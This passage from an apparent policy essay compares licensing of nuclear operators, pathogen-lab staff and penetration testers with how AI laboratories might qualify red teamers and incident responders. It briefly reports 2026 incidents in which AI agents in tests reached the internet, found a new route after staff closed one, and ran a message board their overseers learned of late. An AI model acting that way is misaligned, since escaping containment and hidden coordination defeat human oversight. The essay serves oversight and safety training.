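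After some experience, Dana can apply to become a senior operator, who may work the controls and direct other licensed operators. The written exam for this licence covers seven more subjects, including the limits in the plant's licence, the procedure for approving changes to its design, and how to assess the plant's condition and choose the right procedure in an emergency. She therefore has to know when the plant may run and who may change it. The people at OpenAI who restarted the cyber tests on 7 July had to make a similar judgement about whether the tests could run again.

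### Building a course from the job

NUREG-1021 tells examiners how to test, but somebody still has to decide what operators need to know. American nuclear plants use the systematic approach to training for this (the regulations call it a "systems approach"). It has five steps, which apply equally well to other work. Here they are for one task at an AI laboratory, starting a test in which an unreleased model tries to break into simulated computers:

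1. Analyse the job. An analyst watches experienced operators start several tests, then lists each action and how it could go wrong. The list might include checking which version of the model is loaded, trying to reach the internet from inside the test network, looking for real companies that share a name with an invented target, and confirming who can stop the run.
2. Turn the analysis into learning objectives that describe what a trained person can do. "Understands network isolation" is too vague to test. A better objective is that the trainee, given an unfamiliar network with an unknown number of open routes to the internet, finds all of them within an hour and refuses to start until somebody has closed them.
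3. Design and teach the course around those objectives. The laboratory builds a practice copy of its test network, and an instructor opens a different route each time. One route could run through a service that supplies software packages, as it did at OpenAI. The trainee also practises saying no to a manager who wants the test to start on schedule.
4. Check whether each trainee has mastered the objectives. The trainee prepares a test alone while an examiner, who knows where the open routes are, records what the trainee finds. Someone who closes three routes out of four fails, because a model needs only one.
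5. Evaluate and revise the course by looking at how its graduates perform in the job. If they find open routes but often forget to check the names of the targets, the laboratory changes the course.

The last step would be the most difficult for an AI laboratory. Many mistakes in running a reactor soon change its temperature, pressure or power, which instruments measure. An open network may cause no visible problem, as at Anthropic, and a laboratory that judged its training course by complaints would then find nothing to fix. The laboratory could instead have a second person repeat the checks on a random sample of real tests.

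The first step is also less reliable than it looks, because the analyst can list only failures that somebody has thought of. Instructors who regard a meltdown as impossible will not write a learning objective about recognising one. Part 55 reduces this risk by having examiners draw some of their material from reports of real events at the plants. AI laboratories have far fewer such reports, which is one reason to use the incidents of 2026 in training.

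### Whether licensing made the plants safer

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, says INPO has had a profound effect on how companies run their plants, and cites more than 40 years of steady improvement in plant performance as proof. The improvement is probably real, and no American power reactor has had a core meltdown since 1979. But the institute is praising its own industry's reform, and the trend cannot show how much of the improvement came from training, let alone from the licence.

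The effect of operator training and licensing is hard to isolate because much else changed over the same period. Companies improved their control rooms and emergency procedures and began to share lessons from incidents, while their staff gained decades of experience with the same machines. Some troublesome plants closed, which raised the industry's average performance. The reforms applied to the whole American industry, so there was no group of similar plants with untrained or unlicensed operators for comparison. No independent study seems to have separated these effects.

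A study comparing operators' simulator test results with their later performance in real incidents at the same plants would be more informative than the industry's overall trend. But serious incidents are rare, so the sample would be small. The study would also include only operators who had passed, so researchers, like the personnel manager in Hogarth and colleagues' example, could not see how the rejected candidates would have done.

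The evidence that poor training can do harm is stronger, because investigators traced specific mistakes at Three Mile Island to what the operators had and hadn't learned. This supports testing staff on realistic emergencies. It gives much less support to numbers such as six years or seven shifts, and a laboratory that copied them would be following convention rather than measured results.

### Lighter rules where safety does not depend on the operator

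A newer set of rules, Part 53, adjusts operator requirements to the plant's design. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC, and gives companies another way to license a new reactor. Plants licensed under the older rules remain under Part 55.

*General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (eCFR, 2026) defines two classes of plant under Part 53. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can deal with accidents without human action. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", whose operators need individual licences much like Dana's. The classes are based on how much safety depends on people, so a reactor does not qualify for lighter treatment merely because it is small.

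To enter the self-reliant class, a company must meet five criteria in the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026). The plant must meet its safety limits without relying on human action, and the company's risk analysis must confirm this. The company's description of how functions are divided between people and machines must not assign people any function that safety requires. No credible human error may disable the safety features, and no credible equipment failure may require someone to step in. Finally, people must not be an important part of the plant's backup protection.

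The law automatically grants a general licence to anyone employed as an operator at these plants (eCFR, *Generally licensed reactor operators*, 2026). Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* calls the new class of plant a significant innovation. The table compares the three arrangements. Its middle column is based on the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile (2026), a website that reproduces federal rules.

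| | Part 55 | Part 53, safety depends on operators | Part 53, safety does not depend on operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Individual, after an NRC-approved examination | Individual, after an NRC-approved examination | General, for anyone employed in the post |
| Duration | Six years | Six years | As long as the person holds the post |
| Retesting | Written examination in each cycle of up to 24 months, operating test every year | Complete examination at least every 24 months | At an interval that the employer proposes and the NRC approves |
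| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Employer's programme, with NRC approval | Employer's programme, with NRC approval |
| Medical examination | Every two years | Every two years | No fixed interval in the operator rules |

Even the least demanding arrangement requires more than either OpenAI or Anthropic described in its incident reports. The eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026) requires a course that follows the systematic approach, practice at the controls or on a simulator, an initial examination and periodic retests. An operator who fails a retest must stop work until they have completed any necessary extra training and passed. The employer sets the pass mark, but the NRC must approve the programme, may observe the examinations and can suspend an individual's general licence.

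Part 53 also requires designers to give operators a direct indication of whether important relief valves are open or closed, a lesson from Three Mile Island about equipment rather than training. With that information, the operators in 1979 would have needed much less skill to see what was wrong.

These rules are too new to judge how well they work, and more changes are coming. In May 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a rule to speed up licensing for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the planned publication date for the final rule and lists changes to reactor oversight due in February and March. These changes could affect some of the operator requirements.

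The argument that AI laboratories need better engineering more than better-qualified staff has a parallel in Part 53. Nuclear regulators accept a version of it for reactors, but a company must prove that its design tolerates human error before it gets the lighter rules. The AI test environments of 2026 would not have met that standard, because human error defeated the isolation at Anthropic and only people could stop the agents at OpenAI. A laboratory that wanted to treat its operators like generally licensed reactor operators would need to show that neither could happen again.

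### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear licensing rests on the assumption that a plant will change little. Dana can hold a licence for one plant for six years because its pumps and valves behave much the same from year to year. Even so, the simulator she qualifies on must model the plant's most recent fuel load, and her employer must keep testing the simulator and correcting any differences from the real plant.

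AI models change much faster than nuclear plants. The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed involved four different models within about half a year. A candidate who failed twice and then waited six months, as Part 55 requires, might find that the laboratory had retired the model. Staff would need some retraining after each important change to a system, so a fixed six-year licence would make little sense.

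A laboratory also cannot build a faithful simulator of a new model's behaviour in advance, because it runs the test to find out what that behaviour is. A reactor can behave in ways its operators don't expect, as at Three Mile Island, but it still follows known physics, and a broken valve doesn't adapt to get around a repair. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found a new route to the internet about a day after staff had closed the old one. Exercises based on past incidents could therefore make responders too confident that the next one will be similar.

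The comparison works better for the equipment around the model. A test network consists of ordinary computers and software, so a laboratory can copy it accurately, and probably much more cheaply than a reactor's control room. Operators can practise sealing the copy, finding faults in it and shutting it down. These skills should stay useful longer than knowledge of any one model, although new software would gradually outdate them too.

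Training and exams for incident responders could also borrow a good deal from those for reactor operators. The operators at Three Mile Island had many alarms but misunderstood them, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. A simulator can repeat such a situation with a different cause each time, and critical tasks give examiners a clear way to grade the response. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for alerts already resembles a critical task.

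Red teamers would gain the least from Part 55. Dana's examiner programs a fault into the simulator and can see whether she finds it, and if she makes a serious mistake at the real plant, an instrument will probably show it. But when a red teamer misses a flaw in a model, nothing shows it. Minimum hours would keep red teamers in practice but wouldn't measure how much they miss, so an AI laboratory that adopted Part 55 in full could still have a weak tester with a valid licence and a clean record.

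## Staff of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

People who work with dangerous pathogens, like red teamers, can make mistakes that go unnoticed. If a technician declares a batch of anthrax spores dead while a few are still alive, the test dish may look the same as it would if they were all dead. A nuclear plant's instruments register many serious errors, but a laboratory may see no sign of this one until somebody falls ill or tests the batch again.

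### What a biosafety level covers

Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4. Levels 1 and 2 are for pathogens that pose a minimal to moderate hazard, according to *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Level 3 is for pathogens that can cause serious or fatal infections, such as the SARS virus. Level 4 is for exotic pathogens, such as Ebola, that put staff at high risk of a life-threatening disease that doctors may be unable to treat.

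Each biosafety level adds working practices, containment equipment and building features to the one below. According to Lab Manager, a risk assessment determines the level, so the same organism can need different levels depending on what staff do with it and how much of it they handle. The World Health Organization (WHO) adds in a draft of its biosafety manual's fourth edition that the real risk also depends on the competence of the staff.

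METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) quotes Anthropic's description of its AI safety levels as "modeled loosely after" the biosafety levels, with stricter safety, security and operational measures at each step. In that version of the policy, the level depended on what a model could do. Neither scale grades staff, but a biosafety level is more useful for deciding who should do the work because it depends on the whole procedure. Putting a fixed list of questions to a dangerous model is much easier than supervising it on an open network, even though the model's safety level is the same in both cases.

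### What the rules ask of staff

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the standard American manual, advises laboratories to assess the risk of each procedure but is not binding. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes it with the National Institutes of Health. Binding rules apply to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as potentially severe threats to public health, animals or animal products.

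Suppose Tomas, a technician with ten years of experience at biosafety level 2, takes a job working with anthrax at level 3. He may not handle anthrax or any other select agent, or be able to get hold of one, until the government has approved him after a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* limits this approval to three years at most. It also requires him to have "appropriate education, training, and/or experience", but doesn't define "appropriate".

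An employer must train a laboratory worker in biosafety, containment, security and incident response before he enters an area where anthrax is kept. The *Training* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the course to address his particular work and the risks of the agents he will handle. He needs a refresher every year, or sooner if the laboratory significantly changes its safety plans. The employer must record how it checked that he understood the training.

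These sections set no examination, pass mark or minimum hours. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules. Its *Guidance for Select Agent Regulation Training Requirements* lists slide presentations, written procedures and online self-study among the possible formats. An employer could therefore probably satisfy the training rule with an online course and a quiz. A careful employer would have Tomas practise each task on harmless bacteria, then do it with anthrax beside an experienced colleague, before he worked alone.

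The refresher can be shorter than the first course. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests building it around mistakes that managers have seen, such as staff following a colleague through a secure door without showing their own credentials. This is sensible, but a refresher built this way leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

The government last amended the training and access sections in January 2017. The American policy changes of 2025 and early 2026 did not alter them, and both sections were still in force in August 2026.

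The rules are stricter for more dangerous agents, but the extra requirements are mostly about which staff can be trusted. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) created Tier 1 for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties. The table is based on the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), as it stood in August 2026.

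| Agent | Vetting | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Any select agent | Federal security risk assessment | Before entry, then every year |
| Tier 1, such as anthrax and Ebola | The same, plus suitability checks by the employer before access and throughout the job | The same, plus yearly briefings on insider threats and training in how to report concerns about staff |
| Smallpox | The same as Tier 1, plus a Top Secret clearance for anyone who works unescorted | The same as Tier 1 |

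The rules set three grades of vetting but only one of technical skill. The extra training for Tier 1 is all about colleagues who might be dangerous, not about handling the pathogen. An employer can and should adapt the basic course to the agent, but the rules let the employer decide how skilled Tomas has to be.

### Grading skill separately

*Guidelines for Biosafety Laboratory Competency*, by Delany, Pentella and colleagues, from the CDC and the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), fills some of this gap. It describes the skills that staff need for work at biosafety levels 2 to 4 and groups them into entry level, midlevel for experienced staff, and senior level for supervisors and managers. The skills cover hazards, the equipment and methods that control them, administration, and emergencies.

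Dealing with a spill shows how the three levels can differ. This is an illustration, not the guidelines' own wording:

- An entry-level worker recognises the spill, warns the others, leaves the room if the procedure requires it and calls for help.
- A midlevel worker judges how far the material could have spread, chooses the right way to decontaminate the room and guides the newcomer.
- A senior worker writes the spill procedure, runs drills to find out whether it works, and decides when staff may go back in.

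The expert panel for the guidelines began with a separate set of skills for each biosafety level, but later merged them because the skills were essentially the same even though the risks differed. Someone who is senior at level 2 still starts again at entry level on moving to level 3, and again on moving to level 4. Tomas therefore begins as a novice, though his ten years of experience may help him learn faster.

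This would be a good rule for AI laboratories to copy. A red teamer who is excellent at testing public models would still start under supervision when moving to an unreleased model with dangerous capabilities. The guidelines also count recognising the limits of one's own skills as part of competence. Red teamers need this ability when deciding that there is nothing left to find, and ordinary feedback does little to develop it.

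The guidelines date from 2011 and still seem to be current, since APHL's April 2025 *Competency-Based Position Description Template* for biosafety professionals cites them. APHL is revising its broader competencies for public health laboratories but has not yet published the new version. APHL's *Help Shape the Future of Public Health Laboratory Competencies* describes an October 2026 webinar on the proposals.

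### Trust is a different question

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores. According to GAO, 22 people contracted the disease and five of them died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a veteran anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory. He died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, no test of competence would have stopped him, because he was one of the most competent people in the field.

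The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests that employers assess applicants' suitability by checking their past addresses, jobs, education, criminal records and professional licences, and by interviewing referees and perhaps the applicants themselves. These checks can reveal a false degree, a pattern of arrests, a lie about either, or how a person behaved at work. The guidance advises considering the circumstances of any damaging finding and how long ago the events happened.

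Monitoring continues after that, and staff must report any incident or condition, their own or a colleague's, that could affect someone's ability to work safely or keep the agent secure. If the employer learns that someone has become a "restricted person", it must remove their access immediately. The Federal Select Agent Program's guidance on continuing checks lists, among others, people under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, and people dishonourably discharged from the military.

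These checks can't reliably identify a person with a clean record who intends harm. They also don't show whether an honest person will close a valve properly. A referee may comment on an applicant's technical ability, but that is an opinion, and referees can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

Suitability checks intrude considerably on privacy. Employers may ask referees about an applicant's emotional or mental stability, and some also use credit checks and drug tests. The programme notes that its suitability rules do not override employment or privacy law, so what an employer may collect varies from place to place. Peer reporting could also make the laboratory less safe, because a researcher who expects colleagues to report signs of depression might hide them and avoid treatment. This risk is plausible but has not been measured.

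Vetting also shrinks the pool of recruits. The restricted list bars anyone who has ever been committed to a mental institution. It also bars most nationals of countries the US government designates as repeated sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. An AI laboratory that copied the list would lose some foreign researchers solely because of their nationality.

Even a fairly accurate check can turn away many honest people, because very few applicants are dangerous. Suppose 10,000 people apply over the years and one of them plans to steal a pathogen. A check that wrongly rejects 1% of honest applicants will turn away about 100 of them, whether or not it catches the thief. These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. Pandora Report's *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2024) found that little, if any, quantitative data exists on the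 indirect effects of the cost of complying with biosecurity rules.

Vetting can also fail without anyone noticing. If a check clears someone who intends to steal a pathogen, the employer doesn't find out until a vial goes missing. Inspectors don't catch such mistakes, because at a minimum they look for a formal description of the programme and proof that the right workers have enrolled and been trained, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. An examiner can test a technician by adding live spores to the samples, but testing vetting in the same way would mean planting a would-be thief among the job applicants, which is much harder.

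A laboratory therefore needs both kinds of assessment, and passing one shouldn't make up for a weak result in the other. The same applies to AI, where approval to use a dangerous model has so far depended more on the customer's identity and purpose than on any visible test of skill.

### Live anthrax with a death certificate

The Life Sciences Division at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, used gamma radiation to kill anthrax spores and supplied them to laboratories that were developing defences against biological weapons. These laboratories could work with dead spores without registering for select agents, so safety depended on the spores being dead.

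For each batch, staff irradiated the spores and then tested a small sample for growth. If nothing grew, they issued what they called a death certificate. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), the division certified 86 batches this way between 2004 and 2015.

On 22 May 2015, a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in one of the shipments. The CDC developed a new test, and Dugway ran it on the 33 batches it still had and found live spores in 17.

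CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that a Pentagon review in July 2015 counted 86 laboratories that had received live anthrax samples, and that the CDC then found 97 more that had received them from the first group. The final count was 194 laboratories and contractors. GAO puts the number of shipments at 575. The Army concluded that the shipments had not put public health at risk, and credited safeguards in place over the years.

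#### Why the test missed them

Dugway tested only 5% of each batch, the smallest share at any of the four military laboratories that handled anthrax. If a batch contains *n* live spores spread at random, staff test a share *f* of it, and each live spore in the sample has a probability *g* of growing in time to be detected, the chance of missing all *n* is (1 − *fg*)ⁿ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a batch has 50 live spores and all of them would grow in time to be detected. A 5% sample would miss them all about 8% of the time. But spores injured by radiation can be slow to grow, and Dugway began testing very soon after irradiation. If only one live spore in five grows in time, the chance of a miss rises to about 60%. A small sample and early testing, each a modest weakness, can together make a test nearly useless. The Army's investigators pointed out that the only way to be certain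 would be to test the whole batch, which would leave nothing to ship.

Some spores may also have repaired themselves in storage. The investigators could not tell whether the CDC's new test would have found live spores when Dugway first issued the certificates. If the spores did recover later, even a perfect test at that time would have passed them. A clean report on an AI model has a similar weakness, because a customer may later give the model better tools than the tester had.

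#### Why nobody noticed for a decade

Inspectors visited every two or three years and announced their visits in advance, so laboratories prepared extensively and tended to cut back their work with select agents beforehand. The inspectors read written procedures and checked the building and its cleanliness, but they did not review the methods for producing the spores, so a laboratory could pass even if its central test missed live anthrax.

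Customers had little reason to check material that came with a death certificate. Earlier mishaps, some involving shipments to customers, were also warnings, but the investigators found that Dugway's managers had repeatedly failed to look into them. The managers had blamed outsiders or played down the incidents in reports to headquarters. Some staff had also manipulated or carelessly produced important documents, including death certificates.

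#### How much better staff would have helped

Defense One's *You’re Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) quotes the July review as finding that the staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly". The Army's December report found that they did not always follow the rules, and recommended that the Army consider holding 12 people accountable: five leaders, four people in oversight jobs and three technicians. But the investigators could not show that any person or failing had directly caused the shipments, or that better conduct would have prevented them.

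The flawed test seems to have mattered more than the technicians' conduct. A technician who followed the protocol perfectly could still have certified a live batch, so more practice or a stricter examination on the protocol would not have prevented the wrong certificates. A senior scientist needed to measure how often the test missed live spores by adding a small, known number of injured live spores to a dead batch. This is the strongest argument from this case for giving AI laboratories a senior tier whose members check the tests as well as run them.

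### What changed afterwards

The Pentagon stopped shipments of inactivated anthrax in July 2015. In August, investigators found contamination outside the primary containment in one of Dugway's laboratories, and the CDC suspended the division's registration for all select agents.

Since January 2017, the federal rules have defined a "validated" inactivation procedure as one whose effectiveness the laboratory has confirmed with data from viability tests. The laboratory's Responsible Official, who answers for compliance, must review every such procedure at least once a year, and also when the lead scientist changes or the procedure changes or fails. If the procedure or its test changes, the laboratory must retrain staff.

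The official must investigate every failure. If the cause of a deviation remains unclear, or the failure is discovered after the material has moved elsewhere, the official must tell the government immediately. At OpenAI, leaders did not learn about the agents' message board until more than a week after their own responders found it. An AI laboratory could adapt this rule by naming one person who must be told about every test whose result turns out to be wrong, and who must explain the error or escalate it.

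In 2016 the Army moved Dugway's testing unit under a research centre in Maryland. GAO found in 2018 that the two had no written guidelines for managing conflicts of interest between testing products and developing them. An AI red team that reports to the managers who want to launch the model has much the same problem, however skilled its members are.

By March 2018, the Pentagon reported that it had carried out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations and was working on the other 17. But it had no way to measure whether any of them worked. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation that it develop one.

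### Whether training prevents accidents

Nobody seems to know how many people catch infections in laboratories. The United States appears to have no single register for every laboratory and pathogen. A technician with a fever may assume it came from a child's school, a doctor may not ask about the patient's job, and a mild infection may never be diagnosed. Some people also have reasons to keep quiet. The investigators list failure to tell the chain of command about biological mishaps among the failings at Dugway. Published cases are therefore probably an undercount, but there is no good basis for saying by how much.

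There is little evidence that training reduces accidents. Delany and colleagues call education and training the most effective way to build a safety culture, and they expect competent staff to have fewer accidents. They tested their guidelines by surveying the profession, and at least 88% of the 274 responses agreed with the draft. The survey shows that practitioners found the skills sensible, but it doesn't link those skills to accident rates.

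Comparing accident records from before and after a course could easily mislead, because good training also teaches staff to report accidents. Suppose a laboratory has 20 accidents a year and its staff report five. After a new course, it has 12 accidents and staff report nine. Accidents have fallen by 40%, but reported accidents have nearly doubled, so a manager who judged the course by the records might cancel it.

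To avoid this, a laboratory needs a count that doesn't depend on staff reporting themselves. It can store blood samples from staff and test them later for signs of past infection, or have an observer watch a random sample of procedures. This is easier for an AI laboratory, which can keep complete logs of its tests and have a second team search a random sample for unreported mistakes. If it runs the same search before and after a training course, it can compare the error rates. The search would still miss errors that leave no trace in the logs, including most of the dangers that a red teamer failed to look for.

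## Penetration testers and red teams in government and finance

Penetration testing is probably the established profession most similar to AI red teaming. In both, testers can miss a flaw without anyone noticing. British government bodies and European banks rely on penetration testers' reports, and their regulators have set rules for who may write them.

### Who may test British government systems

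Ines, the AI red teamer, has passed a practical exam in penetration testing, but in Britain she would need more than that to test a ministry's network under CHECK. CHECK is the scheme that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses to approve companies that test public bodies and critical national infrastructure, according to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*. CREST is a not-for-profit body that examines testers and accredits the companies they work for.

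The rules for staff are in the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which has two grades of tester.

| | Team member | Team leader |
|---|---|---|
| Title from the UK Cyber Security Council | Practitioner | Principal or higher |
| Government vetting | SC clearance | SC clearance |
| Employment | Employee or subcontractor, working for only one CHECK company | Permanent employee, working for only one CHECK company |
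| Other requirements | None | A record of satisfactory work with customers |
| Role in a test | Assists a team leader | Leads the team |

SC clearance involves background checks by the government's vetting services. CHECK requires both this clearance and a title, so trustworthiness and skill are assessed separately, as they should be in a pathogen laboratory.

Every test also has a named Primary CHECK Team Leader, who is responsible for the team's behaviour, its methods and its final report. The team and the customer must be able to reach this person throughout the test. Another team leader who took part may write the report, but the primary leader must sign it, and both names appear in it.

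The primary leader must be qualified in the right discipline, either infrastructure (networks and servers) or web applications. CREST notes that a leader who wants to work in both must pass an examination in each and keep both qualifications up to date. An AI laboratory could use the same rule to stop an expert in cyberattack tests from leading a biology test.

The requirements are looser for the technical lead, who oversees all of a company's CHECK work. The lead checks every application to become a team member or team leader before it goes to the NCSC, and is responsible for the quality of reports. The NCSC normally expects the lead to be an experienced penetration tester, but doesn't require this or any professional title. A technical lead could therefore be less qualified than the junior staff whose applications they approve.

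A company that wants to join CHECK needs at least one qualified team leader. It must also submit two recent test reports by a proposed leader, according to *Becoming a CHECK Provider* by The Cyber Scheme, the other main examining body for British testers.

### Why titles replaced approved examinations

Testers used to qualify for CHECK by passing an NCSC-approved examination from CREST or The Cyber Scheme. In November 2024, version 1.1 of the standard replaced these examinations with titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications* says this happened because the Council had created a specialism for security testing and launched titles for it.

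This explains why the NCSC could make the change, but not what was wrong with the examinations. Nobody seems to have published evidence that testers with the old certificates were missing flaws, or that testers with the new titles miss fewer.

Security testers still have to pass a technical examination to gain a professional title. The Cyber Scheme's *Application Guidance for Professional Registration* lists five areas of competence, A to E, and the examination is part of Area A, which covers knowledge, understanding and experience. The other four are communication, leadership and mentoring, integrity, and personal commitment.

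The Principal title requires a harder examination than the Practitioner title. The Chartered title ranks above Principal, but an applicant can get it with the same technical examination as Principal and significant experience of leading teams, according to The Cyber Scheme's *application guide*. The highest title may therefore reflect a longer career more than greater technical skill.

At The Cyber Scheme, applicants fill in a form with examples from their own work, describing the situation, the task, what they did and the result. They also name referees who know their technical work. An assessor who holds at least the title they are applying for then interviews them remotely for about an hour, and other assessors review all the evidence before making an award. Some applicants who already hold a valid technical certificate can submit a written attestation instead of being interviewed.

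CREST (2024) announced that, after a pilot, it no longer required an interview for most applicants in security testing. Two people with the same title may therefore have gone through different assessments.

The added areas have some value, because testers need to be able to explain a serious flaw to the person who must fix it, and a computer-based examination can't show whether someone is honest. But an application based on past successes shows little about the flaws a tester has missed, since the applicant and their referees probably don't know about them. The technical examination is a better way to detect misses, provided candidates have to find flaws that the examiner already knows about.

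Grade names can also mislead, because the same word can mean different levels in different schemes. The UK Government's *Security Testing*, which describes the role in government service, sets "practitioner" as the level of penetration testing skill for a lead tester and "expert" as the level for a principal tester. In CHECK, Practitioner is the title for people who assist a leader. A laboratory hiring a "practitioner" should check which scale is meant.

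CREST (2025) reported an agreement that every title holder must also hold the technical qualification, which lasts three years, so title holders will still need retesting. They will also need 75 hours of professional development in each three-year cycle, although the Council was still working out the details. Three years between examinations is far too long for someone who tests AI models, though it may be reasonable for someone who tests ordinary networks.

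### Whether the change made testers scarcer

Team leaders had until 31 March 2025 to get their title. Team members already registered in early December 2024 had another year, while newcomers needed the title before they could join. Anyone who missed the deadline had to stop CHECK work until they registered.

At one point The Cyber Scheme took about eight weeks to process an application and advised people to apply two to three months before the deadline. At that speed, even a highly skilled team leader who applied on 1 March 2025 could not have done CHECK work for most of April.

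According to CREST, team leaders with a valid qualification could apply for funding to help with the change, and others could get a 30% discount for CREST members. This suggests that the organisers expected cost to deter some people. There seem to be no public figures for how many testers left the scheme, how long customers waited or how prices changed, so the effect on supply is unknown. A temporary dip in supply around each deadline is likely, but a lasting shortage would be harder to attribute to the titles because demand for testers also changes.

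A laboratory that introduces tiers could copy the staggered deadlines, because requiring everyone to qualify at once might force it to delay its tests or ignore its own rules.

### What CHECK does about missed flaws

CHECK prescribes a minimum test, which makes testers less likely to miss some kinds of vulnerability. When testing infrastructure, the team must map the network, scan for open ports, identify the services running on them, and look for vulnerabilities and exploit them. It must then do what a real attacker would do once inside. It must also look for every obvious potential vulnerability within the agreed scope. Testers may use automated scanners, but a report that relies heavily on the scanners' output without interpreting it fails the standard.

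The company and the customer must also agree on a realistic amount of time. If the customer insists on a test that the company thinks won't reveal how vulnerable the system is, the report must record the company's advice and the customer's decision. It must also list the systems out of scope, any sampling, and any customer restrictions that affected the work.

These details make "nothing found" more informative because the reader can see where the team looked. An AI red team could likewise report how many attempts it made, which tools it gave the model, how much computing time it used and which dangers it left untested.

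The NCSC can also read the reports, since every customer contract must allow the testing company to send the NCSC a copy. Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, tells testers to expect frequent and detailed reviews. A reviewer can spot a skipped step, a vague description or a poorly justified severity rating. But if two testers follow every step and only one finds the flaw, their reports may look equally thorough.

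CHECK also relies partly on customers' opinions. Companies must collect feedback as evidence of satisfaction, and a team leader needs a good record with customers. Customers can judge whether the team was punctual, careful and clear, but they can't judge what it missed.

### Attacks on live banks

The European Union's rules for testing banks put more weight on years of experience. They apply to threat-led penetration testing, in which a team imitates the attackers most likely to target a particular bank. The team attacks the bank's live systems while most of its staff, including those defending the systems, don't know about the test. The rules cover major banks, large payment companies, trading venues and insurers, among others, unless an authority decides that the risk doesn't justify a test.

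*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) warns that a simulated attack could crash critical systems or expose data. It also distinguishes these simulations from ordinary penetration testing, which often examines a single system in isolation. Banks must therefore look for testers who have simulated whole attacks, including attacks on staff and procedures.

| | External testers | Internal testers |
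|---|---|---|
| Team | A manager and at least two other testers | A test lead and at least two other members |
| Experience | At least five years for the manager and two for each of two other testers, in penetration testing and red teaming | No fixed number of years |
| Previous assignments | At least five for the team as a whole | No fixed number |
| References | At least five from previous assignments | No fixed number |
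| Certificates | Copies of those that are appropriate by recognised market standards | No particular certificate |
| Other conditions | Detailed CVs and professional indemnity insurance | Employment by the bank, or by an IT provider in its group, for the previous 12 months |

A bank that uses internal testers must write a policy that sets criteria for their competence and conflicts of interest and provides for their training. The authority that supervises the test must consider the requirements for external testers when it decides whether to approve internal ones, so it could reject an inexperienced team. The bank must also use an external team for every third test, and a team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal.

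The regulation names no certificate. A bank has to decide which ones the market recognises, and the authority can disagree.

#### Time and help for the testers

Before the attack phase begins, a separate team of threat intelligence specialists typically spends about four weeks studying the bank and its likely attackers. The bank then chooses at least three attack scenarios. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks.

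How much a team misses depends as much on time as on talent. A good tester with ten working days may overlook a weakness that an average one would find in 60. An AI laboratory that sets high standards for its testers but gives them only a week before launch wastes some of the benefit of those standards. Testing every new model for 12 weeks may be impractical, but the laboratory could set a minimum length for the most dangerous tests.

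The regulation also allows "leg-ups", which are information or access that the bank gives testers when they get stuck. For example, if an attack has three stages and the testers have an even chance of getting past each one unaided, they will reach the third stage in only a quarter of tests, and in the rest they will learn nothing about the bank's defences there. With a password from the bank, they can carry on, and the report can state where they needed help.

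AI testers need the same kind of help. If a model refuses every request about cyberattacks, a tester may learn only that its refusals work. The developer can provide a version that doesn't refuse, so the tester can find out what the model would do if someone got past its safeguards. A tester who doesn't know to ask for this version could mistake refusal for inability and report the model as harmless.

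After the attack, the testers and the bank's defenders have up to ten weeks to replay it together. The testers learn which of their actions the defenders noticed, and both sides can discuss attacks that nobody had time to try. This is better feedback than most red teamers get, but it still misses weaknesses that neither side thought of.

#### When no qualified team is available

In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire external testers who don't meet one or more of the requirements, but it must take and record measures to reduce the added risk. According to the regulation's preamble, this exception is for cases in which the bank can show that no qualified provider is available. Before signing a contract, the bank has to send its evidence to the authority, which can block the choice.

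AI laboratories will need an exception like this more often than banks do, because so few people have tested dangerous models. For example, a laboratory might have nobody qualified to lead a test involving a rare pathogen. It could appoint a less experienced tester, have a second team repeat part of the work, and explain the decision in the report. Someone outside the team that wants to launch the model should be able to refuse the exception.

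#### What five years shows

A minimum number of years of experience is easy to check and keeps out beginners, which is worthwhile when a mistake could stop payments. It is weaker evidence that a team will find a system's vulnerabilities, because neither years of work nor customers' references show much about what the testers missed.

No published study seems to have compared teams that meet these thresholds with teams that don't. A five-year experience requirement would also be a poor fit for AI, because red teaming of large language models barely existed as a job in 2021. A laboratory that copied the requirement would exclude almost everyone, including the people who know the current models best.

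### CREST's two accreditations for AI

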